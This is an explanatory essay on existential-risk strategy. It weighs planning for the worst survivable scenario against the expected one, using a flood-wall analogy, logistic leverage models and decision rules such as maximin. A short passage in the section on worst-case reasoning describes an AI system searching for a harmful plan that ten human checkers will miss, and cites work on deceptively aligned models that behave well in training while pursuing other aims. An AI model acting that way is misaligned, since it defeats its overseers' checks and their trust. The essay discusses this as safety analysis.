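# Planning for the Most Dangerous Survivable Scenario in Existential-Risk Strategy

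## What does it mean to plan for the most dangerous survivable scenario?

Planning for the most dangerous survivable scenario means preparing for a future worse than the expected one, as long as preparation could still bring humanity through it. It is a way of deciding where to put effort against existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The phrase is a description rather than an established term. The reasoning appears in work on AI and on catastrophic pandemics, usually without a name, and can't be credited to any single author.

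A town planning a flood wall illustrates the reasoning. According to UC Davis, river channels tend to be about large enough for the peak flow that comes every one to three years, though real rivers don't follow this rule neatly. So the flood the town will probably see next year does little harm. A larger flood, such as one three metres above the banks, would destroy the town unless it had a wall. The soil and the town's budget allow a wall of at most four metres, so a seven-metre flood would go over any wall the town could build.

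Each of these floods is a scenario, meaning one way the future could go, described in enough detail to plan for and given a probability. The town's scenarios fall into three bands.

| Band | Flood above the banks | No wall | Four-metre wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe without further effort | under 1 metre | town survives | town survives |
| Decided by effort | 1 to 4 metres | town perishes | town survives |
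| Lost whatever the town does | over 4 metres | town perishes | town perishes |

A scenario's baseline survival is the probability of surviving it if nobody prepares any further. Its leverage is how much one more unit of effort raises the value of the outcome, given that the scenario occurs. Baseline survival alone is a poor guide because it is close to zero for both a three-metre flood and a seven-metre flood, even though their leverage differs. A scenario counts as survivable if some preparation now available would give a real chance of survival. For the town, floods stop being survivable somewhere above four metres.

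The boundaries between bands are less sharp in real floods than in the table. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (1986) accepts that no design can keep a large enough flood from overtopping a levee, but its engineers can choose which stretch the water overtops first. Water that enters there collects behind the levee and cushions the other stretches when the river overtops them too. Some effort is therefore useful even in the band that is treated as lost in the table.

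### The principle and its two forms

The principle is that people who work to prevent human extinction should prepare for a scenario worse than the one they expect, as long as preparation could still determine whether humanity survives it. The scenario they expect is the median of their probability distribution, meaning that worse and better scenarios are equally likely.

In the strong form of the principle, planners identify the worst scenario that is still survivable and prepare for that one. In the weak form, they weight every scenario by how likely it is and how much effort would change it, then allocate resources accordingly.

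In the town, a planner who follows the strong form builds a four-metre wall. One who follows the weak form might build the same wall, if floods of between three and four metres are common enough. But suppose such floods come once in ten thousand years, and the fourth metre costs as much as the other three together. The second planner then stops at three metres and spends the rest of the money on something else, perhaps a second road out of the valley. The strong form does give builders the single design target they need. It also looks better here than it often will elsewhere, because a wall that holds back four metres of water also holds back two, while preparations for a sudden disaster can be useless in a gradual one.

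Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) gives a short version of the argument behind the weak form. Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, assumes that nobody knows how hard alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, will be. If the odds of success follow an S-shaped curve as progress catches up with difficulty, a given amount of extra progress helps most where the odds are about even, and very little where the probability of disaster is 1% or 99%. This counts against the strong form, because the worst survivable scenario probably has poor odds, which more effort would improve only slightly.

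The best target can also shift away from even odds. A reader who replied beneath Shlegeris's essay pointed out that if everyone else is working on cases with a 50% chance of disaster and nobody is working on those with 90%, a newcomer should probably take the 90% cases. The same reader thought that progress might well be easier where the chance of disaster is only 10%, which is a reason to favor safer cases. The weak form allows for both points, since how crowded and how tractable a scenario is affect how much difference one more person's effort would make, but the strong form leaves them out.

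Shlegeris noted that the argument directs people towards surprisingly bad scenarios only if they think disaster is less likely than not. By the same reasoning, someone more pessimistic should aim at scenarios better than she expects. If the town's median flood were seven metres, for example, the most dangerous flood it could survive would be smaller than the median.

### Choosing a scenario and forecasting one

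Anyone who proposes a four-metre wall in a town used to half-metre floods will hear that the danger is far-fetched. Whether that is a good objection depends on what the proposer was claiming. Mary Phuong, another AI safety researcher, suggested to Shlegeris that worst-case thinking covers two separate questions. The first is when to believe that things will go badly because they actually will. The second is when to focus on the cases where things go badly, which means choosing which part of the probability distribution to work on without changing the distribution itself.

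The principle is only about where to work, so a forecaster who expects half a metre of water and an engineer who builds for four metres don't disagree. Shlegeris applied this distinction to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. If someone expects the bad outcome, they have to dispute the odds, for instance by showing that an adversary is searching for the weak spot (one of several other reasons for worst-case thinking). But a person who has only chosen to work on that outcome can agree that it would be surprising and reply that effort makes the biggest difference there.

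The planner still needs a probability for the four-metre flood, and if a hydrologist proved that the river cannot rise above two metres, her plan would be refuted. But she must not let her choice to plan for that flood change her estimate of how likely it is, so that after a year of drawing up plans she starts telling people it is coming.

A number called P(doom) makes such leaks easy. P(doom) is a person's overall probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, an event that brings about extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. It is a forecast, and choosing a grim scenario to work on gives nobody a reason to raise it. It is also a poor basis for deciding what to work on. Take two people who both put P(doom) at 20%. One thinks that a fifth of possible futures are lost whatever anyone does and that the rest are safe. The other thinks that three fifths are safe and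 that the remaining two fifths are coin tosses which more work could tilt. They report the same number, and the median scenario is safe for both of them, yet the first has no reason to do anything and the second has a great deal to do. (Shlegeris also uses P(doom) for the odds within a single scenario. Baseline survival covers that meaning and avoids the confusion.)

The AI debate also describes scenarios in terms of takeoff and timelines. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or decades. Timelines are forecasts of when AI of a stated high ability will first exist. Whether it is close or distant, a takeoff can be fast or slow, so a planner has to settle timelines and takeoff speed separately. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives both. Its timeline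 is that an uncontrolled surge in AI ability might begin in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and its takeoff speed is that the surge might carry the world from near normality to rule by a superintelligence over a year or two. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compared a slow takeoff to a climate that warms by a few degrees in a century, and a fast one to a rise of 100 degrees in a week.

In a brief reply to people who expect a slow takeoff and plenty of time, Yampolskiy said that a fast takeoff is likely and that, since nobody knows the actual speed, it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. Phuong's distinction separates the forecast from the advice, so a reader who thinks a fast takeoff is improbable can still accept the advice.

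Some authors deliberately separate planning for a scenario from predicting it. Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), a strategy for an imaginary AI company, opens by listing its assumptions, including that AI could take over AI research within three years and that vastly superhuman AI might follow within another year. Readers can see which scenario the plan is for and ask separately how likely it is. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, is labeled a recommendation, not a prediction. It describes a future the group hopes for rather than a bad case to prepare for, but the label also guards against mistaking a scenario for a forecast.

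### The pull of the median, and the lack of a second attempt

Planning for the median scenario makes sense when the loss from a wrong guess grows in proportion to the size of the error and is the same in both directions, because the median then minimises expected loss. A baker deciding how many loaves to make is in roughly that position. The town faces unequal losses, because a wall one metre too high wastes money, while a wall one metre too low lets the flood destroy the town. Suppose, for simplicity, that each metre of shortfall is nine times as bad as each metre of excess. The wall height that minimises expected loss is then the one that the flood has only a 10% chance of exceeding, which is well above the median.

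Planning for the median is also easy to defend in a meeting, and events seem to confirm it, because in nearly every year a town without a flood wall turns out not to need one. Tables from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers show how the risk grows over a longer period. If a river has a 1% chance of exceeding a given flood level in any one year, the chance that it does so at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Part of the mistake is therefore to plan for the median year instead of the median century. The median year is harmless, but the worst flood of the median century is one that comes about once in 145 years. Planners who consider the whole period in which a danger lasts will correct for this. They will still go wrong if they plan for the median century when even that century is safe and the town's survival depends on the less likely ones.

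Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, offered an explanation for such habits. People learned to manage risk from dangers that recur and leave survivors, such as car accidents, earthquakes, influenza epidemics and even world wars. Planning for the typical case is tolerable with these dangers because, after a flood for example, the survivors can build higher. Bostrom called these risks endurable and contrasted them with terminal ones, which kill their victims or cripple them permanently. An existential risk, on his definition, is terminal for humanity as a whole, and he concluded that trial and error cannot work against it because nobody is left to learn from the error. The flood tables have further columns for a second and a third flood above the same level within the century, with chances of 26% and 8%, whereas a table for extinction would have only the first column.

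The choice of scenario therefore matters more for existential risks than for local disasters. A town that prepares for the wrong flood suffers one disaster and then corrects its plan, but if humanity prepares for the wrong scenario, the loss includes every later generation. Bostrom noted that counting those generations multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on how heavily one discounts the future.

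This argument depends more on permanence than on death. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, listed outcomes that analysts fear about as much as extinction: a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, a world dictatorship that nobody can ever remove, and a climate that permanently supports far fewer people. By contrast, Bostrom classed even a horrible Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable, because humanity could recover. Philosophers disagree over whether to define existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential or by the loss of expected value, though Greaves suggested that the two definitions are equivalent on the best reading of "potential". On either definition, "survival" in the principle means keeping a future worth having.

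The lack of a second attempt also makes the median less reliable. The town can estimate its floods from a record of past ones. There is no such record for human extinction, so a planner's distribution is only her best judgement at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to act on the probabilities they have.

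But he may overstate the case against trial and error. Bostrom himself acknowledged in a footnote that small meteor impacts help people estimate the chance of a large one, though he thought most serious existential risks have no such precedent. When milder versions of a danger come first, planners can start with the median scenario and adjust as these warnings arrive. Whether such warnings would come early enough with AI to act on depends largely on the speed of takeoff.

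## Why might an unlikely scenario deserve most of the effort?

A planner who can hire one more researcher doesn't know which scenario she is in. To find out what the researcher is worth, she has to consider every scenario and weight each one by its probability:

value of one more unit of effort = Σ pᵢ × Δsᵢ × Vᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of scenario i, Δsᵢ is how much the extra effort raises the chance of surviving it, and Vᵢ is how much survival would then be worth. The Σ means adding up the products for all the scenarios. To begin with, let V be the same in every scenario, so that only p and Δs matter.

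Planning for the median comes close to looking at p alone, but a small p can go with a large Δs. If effort adds ten percentage points to survival in a scenario with a probability of 5%, it adds half a point overall. It would add exactly as much by gaining one point in a scenario with a probability of 50%. How frightening a scenario is doesn't appear in the formula at all, and a horrifying scenario earns effort only if the effort would change how it ends. (Some decision rules leave out p instead, and they need a separate defence.)

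Δs, the amount by which one researcher raises humanity's chance of survival, is the difficult term because nobody can measure it. Planners therefore need a model of how that chance changes with effort.

### The logistic model

Shlegeris's S-shaped curve, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, is one such model. It is a logistic function of the difference between alignment progress and the difficulty of the problem:

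s = 1 / (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty))

The number e is about 2.718. When progress equals difficulty, s is 50%. It approaches 100% as progress rises further above difficulty and 0% as it falls further below. Suppose humanity survives if its progress plus luck exceeds the difficulty, where good and bad luck are equally likely and extreme luck is rare. If luck follows a logistic distribution, the chance of survival is given by exactly this formula.

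The model is easier to use with odds, the chance of survival divided by the chance of disaster. Each extra unit of progress multiplies the odds by e. One unit raises the chance of survival from 50% to 73%, but from 2% to only about 5%, and from 98% to only a little over 99%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI risk, illustrated this arithmetic with a dialogue in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). Amber has invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries. The head of the company has given no serious thought to thieves who might trick the drones into handing over money. Amber begs Coral, a security expert, to give him some tips, arguing that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would help many people. Coral replies that advice multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. She puts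 the odds against the project at about a million to one. If her tips improved them fivefold, they would be 200,000 to one, and the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. She would feel differently about a project that began with a 15% chance, because the same fivefold improvement would raise it to 47%.

A small step of progress raises the chance of survival, s, by about the size of the step times the slope of the curve, which is s(1 − s). The slope is 0.25 when s is 50%, 0.09 when s is 10% or 90%, and 0.0196 when s is 2% or 98%. It is largest at even odds because two numbers that add up to one have their largest product when they are equal.

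### Three scenarios

This example uses invented numbers to show how the formula and the logistic curve combine. A planner believes the future will be mild, severe or extreme, with the probabilities and baseline survival in the table.

| Scenario | Probability | Baseline survival | Slope | Probability × slope | Share of the value of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60% | 98% | 0.0196 | 0.0118 | 13% |
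| Severe | 30% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.0750 | 85% |
| Extreme | 10% | 2% | 0.0196 | 0.0020 | 2% |

The median scenario is mild, so the planner would be right to say that she expects humanity to be fine. Yet 85% of the value of her next unit of effort comes from the severe scenario, which she thinks will probably not happen. An extra unit of effort does about 13 times as much good in the severe scenario as in the mild one, so the mild one would have to be about 13 times as probable to matter more. If she keeps the extreme scenario at 10%, the severe one matters more than the mild one until its probability falls below 7%, by which point the mild one has reached 83%.

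Summed across the table, the planner's chance of survival is 74%, so her P(doom) is 26%. The extreme scenario accounts for nearly 10 of those 26 points, more than a third of the danger she sees, but only 2% of what she can do to reduce it. If she divided her effort in proportion to the danger, she would put far too much effort into the extreme scenario.

The case for putting most of the effort into the severe scenario depends on an honest estimate of its probability, p. When her prospects look hopeless, Yudkowsky's Amber proposes to assume that Coral is wrong, because Amber can succeed only in a world where that is true. Coral replies that she could perhaps accept such a move once in a lifetime, but that unlikely assumptions multiply quickly and soon describe a world that is almost certainly not real. Amber is assuming an easier world, but the same multiplication applies to a planner who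 keeps adding dangers. Suppose that the severe scenario requires three independent assumptions, each with a probability of 30%. Its probability is then 2.7%, and even with even odds of survival it matters less than the mild scenario does in the table. Keeping p in the formula accounts for this, while simply deciding to "assume the severe case" ignores it.

### How safe is the likely scenario?

The result is more sensitive to baseline survival in the mild scenario than to anything else in the table. If baseline survival is 80% instead of 98%, the slope in the mild scenario rises to 0.16, and that scenario contributes 0.096 against the severe scenario's 0.075. Below about 85%, the planner should put most of her effort into the mild scenario, because it is likely and its outcome is uncertain.

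People who work on AI disagree about this figure. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, running from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and P versus NP (a famous unsolved problem in computer science) to impossible. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the same company, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he expects people to succeed if the problem is only as hard as the steam engine, but that its difficulty could very possibly be closer to Apollo's. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026) replies that humanity would probably die even then, unless governments and AI developers began to take extinction more seriously. In terms of the example, Hubinger treats the easy scenario as nearly safe, which favours working on harder ones, while his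 critic thinks the outcome of the easy scenario is still far from settled. They could agree on how likely each level of difficulty is and still disagree about which one the next researcher should work on.

Estimates of the difficulty itself are too loose to settle the matter. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) compares problems in person-years, or years of one person's full-time work. It estimates 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for steam engine safety, about three and a half million for the rocketry that led up to and through Apollo, and somewhere between 3,600 and 27,000 for AI safety research so far. Its author guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% done. Most of these figures are rough estimates from chatbots, which disagreed about how much AI safety work had already been done. Even a generous reading leaves the difficulty uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more. A planner shouldn't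 take an 85% share literally when the inputs are this poor. She can still conclude from the model that a likely scenario deserves little extra effort if she has good grounds for thinking it safe, and a lot if she doesn't.

A participant in an online debate about takeoff speed gave an example in which the likely scenario is also the one to work on. He had been told that hoping for a slow takeoff was a kind of flinching, since survival might turn out to be hard. He asked readers to suppose that a slow takeoff has a probability of 80% and a fast one 20%. Strategy A has a 50% chance of working if takeoff is slow and no chance if it is fast, while strategy B has a 5% chance either way. Strategy A then gives a 40% chance of survival and strategy B gives 5%, although only B offers any hope in a fast takeoff. Even a strategy certain to work in a fast takeoff, but useless in a slow one, would give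 only a 20% chance of survival. With these success rates, B is better than A only when a fast takeoff is more than 90% likely.

This example contradicts the slogan "prepare for the worst case" but is consistent with the formula. Its slow takeoff isn't mild in the table's sense, because survival depends entirely on which strategy people choose. If humanity had a 98% chance of surviving a slow takeoff anyway, no strategy could raise that chance by 50 percentage points.

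### Even odds and the edge of survival

In the logistic model, planners who follow the strong form of the principle usually choose the wrong target. A planner who counted the extreme scenario as survivable would put all their effort into a scenario that holds 2% of the value.

The best scenario to target may be one where survival is already more likely than not, because milder scenarios are often more probable and the formula multiplies slope by probability. Suppose that, across a range of scenarios, whenever one has odds of survival four times worse than another, it is also half as probable. The product of probability and slope then peaks where baseline survival is 75%. More generally, if probability falls with difficulty as e^(−λ × difficulty), the peak is at s = (1 + λ)/2, where s is baseline survival. When λ reaches 1, scenarios become rarer as fast as their odds worsen, and there is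 no peak because an extra unit of effort is always worth more in a safer scenario. The model therefore favours an unlikely scenario only when probability falls slowly as difficulty rises. Wide uncertainty about difficulty, which the person-year estimates suggest, is one reason to think it does.

But the slope describes only a small step, such as one more researcher or one more grant. A programme large enough to multiply the odds of survival by 100 does the most good where baseline survival is 9%, which it raises to 91%. Where baseline survival is 50%, it would add only 49 points, because survival can't rise past 100%. In the three-scenario example, a programme of that size gets 66% of its value from the severe scenario and 29% from the extreme one, which accounted for only 2% of the value for the planner with one researcher to place. A government that controls most of the world's effort should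 therefore focus on less survivable scenarios than a single scientist should, which makes the strong form a better guide for the government than for the scientist.

Planning for the most dangerous survivable scenario works better when the chance of survival falls steeply as the danger increases. A flood wall holds until the water passes the top and then fails, so a town's chance of survival drops from nearly 100% to nearly zero within a few centimetres. The flood that gives the town even odds is then almost the same height as the worst flood it can survive, and an engineer loses little by planning for the second instead of the first. The two differ more when nobody knows exactly what it takes to survive and the chance of survival falls gradually.

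### If the curve isn't logistic

Nobody has observed the curve that relates alignment research to human survival, and Shlegeris introduced the logistic function with a "maybe", so the three-scenario calculation is worth repeating with other curves.

| How survival responds to effort | Baseline survival with the highest leverage | Mild | Severe | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 50% | 13% | 85% | 2% |
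| S-curve from normally distributed luck | 50% | 19% | 78% | 3% |
| S-curve with very long tails (Cauchy) | 50% | 1% | 99% | under 1% |
| Many separate dangers, all cut by the same fraction | 37% | 10% | 84% | 6% |
| Straight line | none | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The two other S-curves assume that luck follows a different distribution, but they barely change the conclusion. If luck is normally distributed, the mild scenario has to be about 8 times as probable as the severe one, rather than 13 times, to deserve more effort.

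The row about separate dangers is based on a different model of how disaster happens. Shlegeris pointed out that there may be a hundred ways for an AI project to fail, each unlikely, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels the training data. Survival then requires avoiding all of them. If the dangers are independent and effort reduces all of them by the same fraction, leverage peaks when the baseline chance of survival is 37%. The severe scenario still comes out far ahead.

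The argument for starting with the severe scenario fails if work reduces risk at the same constant rate in every scenario. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that each year of alignment research lowers the existential risk from AI by about one percentage point, so removing an initial risk of 50% would take fifty years. That estimate is for the overall risk. If the same rate held within each scenario, a year of work would add one point to the chance of survival in whichever scenario it targeted, and the planner should start with the most probable one, the mild scenario. But two years of work would remove that scenario's two points of risk, and the severe scenario would then be the best target again.

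The 2022 estimate treats the straight line as a reasonable average over decades, and it allows that returns may diminish as researchers solve the easier problems. That is a weak reason to prefer the line to an S-curve. A project far from success usually lacks several things at once, and supplying one of them doesn't rescue it. This is a better reason to expect an S-curve, in which survival responds slowly at both ends. Coral thought the drone company was such a project. Its head had no sense of how thieves might attack the system, wouldn't have listened to an adviser who did, and was hurrying to beat his competitors.

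### Why planners spread their effort

If returns never diminished and every project served just one scenario, a planner following the formula would spend her whole budget on the severe one. Planners rarely do this, and they are mostly right not to.

The logistic model assumes that progress helps in all three scenarios. Much real work is this general. For example, a reliable way to tell whether an AI system is lying would help whether alignment turned out to be easy or hard. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, rate a problem as more important if solving it would prevent many kinds of existential failure. To match a general project in the model, a project that helps only in the severe scenario has to produce 18% more progress there. A project that helps only in the mild scenario has to produce 7.5 times as much progress as the general one, and a project that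 helps only in the extreme scenario has to produce 45 times as much. Specialising in the severe scenario is therefore easy to justify, but specialising in the extreme one requires an exceptional opportunity.

Diminishing returns are another reason to spread effort across scenarios. The first people to work on a problem solve the easiest parts, so those who follow make less progress. Suppose that each doubling of the effort on a scenario brings the same gain in progress there. The best division then gives each scenario a share of the budget equal to its share in the first table, as long as the gains are small enough to leave the slopes roughly unchanged. Out of a hundred researchers, 85 should work on the severe scenario, even though it is unlikely, 13 on the mild one and 2 on the extreme one. The rule applies to everyone's combined effort, so if 95 researchers already work on the severe scenario,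 the next one should work on another.

Anthropic adopted a strategy of this kind. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing training techniques are already largely sufficient to make advanced AI safe. In intermediate ones, safety requires a great scientific effort that can succeed, and in pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable. The company declined to bet on any one of them and described its approach as a portfolio. It expected safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenarios and very little in the pessimistic ones, the same pattern as in the logistic model.

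It did have plans for the pessimistic scenarios, though. In those, it would collect evidence that safety techniques don't work and warn the world's institutions, so that they could stop anyone from building dangerous systems. A table with one slope per scenario is therefore too simple, because leverage depends on both the scenario and the type of work. If alignment is unsolvable, another year of alignment research achieves nothing, but a convincing demonstration that it is unsolvable might save everyone. Before giving up on a scenario, a planner should ask whether a kind of work other than her usual one could still help.

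Some work helps in one scenario and does harm in another, so Δs is negative for some terms of the sum. Anthropic argued that it had to study the largest models because the worst problems might not appear in smaller ones, and acknowledged that this could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. Critics of the strategy replied that building bigger models is fairly harmless if alignment is easy but reckless if it is nearly impossible, and that a portfolio covering every scenario makes it too easy to justify whatever the company already wants to do. The company still has to answer that objection if it uses the formula, because it must estimate the damage in each scenario as well as the benefit. The logistic curve is equally steep in both directions, so a setback does the most harm at even odds, where progress also helps most.

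### When survival isn't worth the same everywhere

The calculations so far give survival the same value in every scenario, but it may be worth less after a severe scenario than after a mild one. Survivors could end up under emergency governments that never give up their powers, for example. Only a large difference would change the planner's priorities. If surviving the severe scenario is worth half as much as surviving the mild one, the severe scenario still accounts for 73% of the value of her effort. She should switch to the mild scenario only if survival in the severe one is worth less than about a sixth as much.

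A bigger change comes from work that improves the future without affecting whether anyone survives to see it. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay on the website of the research group Forethought, argues that events other than existential catastrophes can also have effects that last for astronomical lengths of time. It concludes that people who care equally about all generations should, besides reducing existential risk, try to influence the values, institutions and distribution of power that this century may fix in place. Leverage then has two parts, because effort can raise s, the chance of surviving, or V, the value of having survived:

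leverage = Δs × V + s × ΔV

The second part is largest where survival is most likely. Work that made every surviving future 1% better would be worth nearly as much to the planner as a tenth of a unit of progress on survival, and 79% of its value would come from the mild scenario. A planner who employs both alignment researchers and constitutional lawyers might reasonably have the researchers prepare for the severe scenario and the lawyers for the mild one.

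The formula also treats the danger as a one-time event, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a danger that persists. They measure safety in "nines of reliability", so that a 90% chance of success is one nine and 99.99% is four. (The number of nines is k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the chance of success.) As a deliberate simplification, they assume that an existential catastrophe could strike at any time, at a constant average rate. Each additional nine then cuts the rate tenfold and makes civilisation last ten times as long on average, so they conclude that the returns to extra safety do not diminish steeply.

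That is very different from the logistic model's result for a scenario that is already 98% safe. Both can be correct, because one applies to a danger faced once and the other to a danger that recurs. Removing nearly all of a one-time 2% risk raises the chance of survival by at most two percentage points. But if humanity faces a 2% risk every century, it can expect to last about fifty centuries, and cutting the risk to 0.2% extends that to about five hundred. Suppose the baseline figures in the three-scenario table were chances of surviving each century, and the value of the future grew in proportion to how long civilisation lasted. The mild scenario would then account for about 99% of the value of effort, and the case for concentrating on the severe one would fail.

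A planner therefore has to decide whether a risk is a one-time passage, which humanity either gets through or doesn't, or a standing hazard. Engineered pandemics look like a standing hazard, since the knowledge of how to make a pathogen doesn't go away. Many accounts of AI takeoff describe a passage that ends with humanity either losing control for good or having AI systems it can trust to help with later dangers. A scenario that will probably never occur can deserve most of the effort if the risk is a passage.

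## How does this differ from always preparing for the worst case?

A planner who puts 85% of her effort into a severe scenario she doesn't expect is making a narrower argument than someone who always assumes the worst, though the two can sound alike. Her argument depends on the scenario's 30% probability, whereas some rules proposed by decision theorists are based only on the worst outcome, regardless of its likelihood. People also have several other reasons for worst-case thinking, and evidence that refutes one often doesn't refute the others.

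### Other reasons for worst-case thinking

Shlegeris wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* after he noticed that he had been confusing two of these reasons. One is that an adversary is searching for your weak point. Suppose ten clever people check everything an AI system proposes to do, and the system is trying to get something harmful past them. It will probably find a plan whose danger all ten overlook, even if nearly all of its possible plans are harmless, because it doesn't choose among them at random. Blocking most of the dangerous plans achieves little for the same reason.

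Yudkowsky has urged alignment researchers to approach such situations with a security mindset, the habit of asking how an intelligent attacker would break a system. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay defended this habit as a way of getting the odds right, though people sometimes take it for pessimism. Suppose a cash machine pays out twice when someone presses six keys in a certain order. Ordinary customers will rarely press that sequence, so the flaw hardly matters until a thief looks for it and uses it to empty the machine.

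The claim about an adversary is therefore a forecast. Shlegeris says that to refute it, a critic has to show that nobody is searching for a weak point, that there isn't one, or that it is too hard to find. None of these points refutes an argument from leverage. For that, a critic should show that work on the bad scenario would make no difference there, or that the effort would do more good in another scenario, though neither finding would make an attack less likely.

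Shlegeris had confused this reason with another, which is that most of the possibilities are bad. Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training has more ways to produce a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in training while pursuing other aims, than a reliably aligned one. But training doesn't search for a dangerous model. Shlegeris points out that if half the models it might produce were aligned, humanity would have a 50% chance, while an adversary choosing among the same models would pick a bad one every time. The risk from training therefore depends on how common dangerous models are, whereas an adversary needs only one that it can find. To refute a claim that most possibilities are bad, one has to argue about their distribution.

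The difference is less clear when a risk is repeated. Another reader observed that developers may keep training new systems until one turns out to be dangerous. If one training run in a thousand produces a dangerous system, a single run is fairly safe, but after about 700 independent runs the chance that at least one has produced one reaches 50%.

Many unlikely failures can also add up to a large risk. Besides the terrorist who joins the labelling team, a disgruntled employee, a careless intern or a group of pranksters might corrupt the training data. A hundred independent failures with a 1% chance each leave only a 37% chance of avoiding them all. Everyone agrees that each failure is far-fetched, so a critic has to show that the total risk is small. If each failure has only a 0.01% chance, the chance of avoiding all hundred is 99%. If the 1% failures have a common cause, so that they happen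 together or not at all, the chance of trouble is only 1%. By contrast, a leverage argument can rest on a single scenario, so adding up the dangers doesn't test it.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, contributed a reason based on the planning fallacy, people's tendency to plan too optimistically. Suppose a contractor promises a town its flood wall in two years, but the town's last five building projects each took twice as long as promised. The council should then expect to wait four years. The contractor could refute this by showing that her own past estimates were accurate, or that she has already doubled her figure. The planning fallacy justifies only a correction to the median. The argument from leverage applies even when the planner already believes her median is right, so a good forecasting record doesn't refute it. She should be careful not to count the same pessimism twice,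 first in her probabilities and then in her choice of scenario.

Of the reasons for assuming the worst case, the one most like leverage comes from cryptography. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. They knew that usually nobody is listening, but a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one. If no such method existed, they would learn that they had to keep eavesdroppers away by other means. Shlegeris says alignment researchers do something similar when they design a training method assuming they will have no tools for inspecting a model's inner workings. They expect to have some tools, but they want a method that doesn't rely on them.

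A plan's worst result can't be better than its average result, so a plan that is good enough in the worst case is good enough on average. But the plan with the best worst case may not have the best average, and there may be no plan that is good enough in the worst case. One reader of the essay expected most worst-case assumptions to make the alignment problem impossible. Proof of that would refute this reason for making them, as would proof that the solution doesn't carry over to easier cases. An argument from leverage would still hold if the solution didn't carry over, because work that helps only in the severe scenario can still be the best use of a planner's time. But that argument requires a probability for the scenario, which the cryptographers didn't need.

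Reviewers on LessWrong, the forum that published the essay, disagreed about it. One called it a list with "no clear through-line" and complained that it gave people things to say when challenged without explaining the deeper differences between the arguments. Another said it had cleared up a confusion they hadn't known they had. The first reviewer is partly right, but the formula for the value of effort provides much of the missing explanation. Four of the arguments (adversaries, possibilities that are mostly bad, accumulating failures and optimistic planning) are reasons to think disaster more probable. The cryptographers' reason concerns how many scenarios a piece of work helps in, while leverage is how much the work helps in a given scenario.

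### Maximin

Several formal rules also focus on the worst outcome. To compare them, suppose the planner must choose between two plans with these chances of survival.

| | Mild scenario | Severe scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 97% | 60% | 0% |
| Plan B | 99% | 30% | 0% |

Under maximin, she would choose the plan whose worst possible result is least bad, regardless of how likely each scenario is. Neither plan can improve her 0% chance of survival in the worst scenario, so they tie. Maximin therefore gives her no reason to prefer Plan A, even though it doubles her chance of survival in the severe scenario.

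The economist John Harsanyi associated the rule with Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), and recalled that the prevailing view from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s favored it and similar rules. The philosopher John Rawls later used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their place in it, and argued that they would judge each arrangement by how it treated the worst off.

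Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected to maximin with the case of a New Yorker who is offered a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job, she has to fly there the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a dull job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Maximin requires her to stay, however safe the flight and however much she wants the Chicago job. By the same rule she could never cross a street. Harsanyi thought the underlying fault was a failure of continuity. As the probability of a crash shrinks towards zero, its influence on her decision should shrink too, but under maximin it stays the same until the crash becomes impossible.

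Rawls favored a tie-breaking rule that helps the planner only if the plans are exactly tied in the worst case. When two societies are equally good for the worst-off person, he compared them from the point of view of the second worst off, and so on. Applied to scenarios, this rule selects plan A, which is better in the severe one. But if plan B gave a 0.1% chance of survival in the extreme scenario, there would be no tie, and the planner would have to choose B, giving up 30 percentage points in the severe scenario for a tenth of a point in the extreme one. This would be true even if the extreme scenario were as improbable as a plane crash, or far more so.

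Harsanyi instead defended maximising expected value, which here means weighting the chance of survival in each scenario by that scenario's probability. If the mild, severe and extreme scenarios have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, plan A gives a 76.2% chance of survival and plan B gives 68.4%. If the probabilities are 95%, 4% and 1%, plan B is slightly better, at 95.25% against 94.55%. Plan A gains 30 percentage points in the severe scenario and loses two in the mild one, so it is better whenever the mild scenario is less than 15 times as likely as the severe one. The extreme scenario doesn't need to be excluded, because both plans give the same chance of survival in it.

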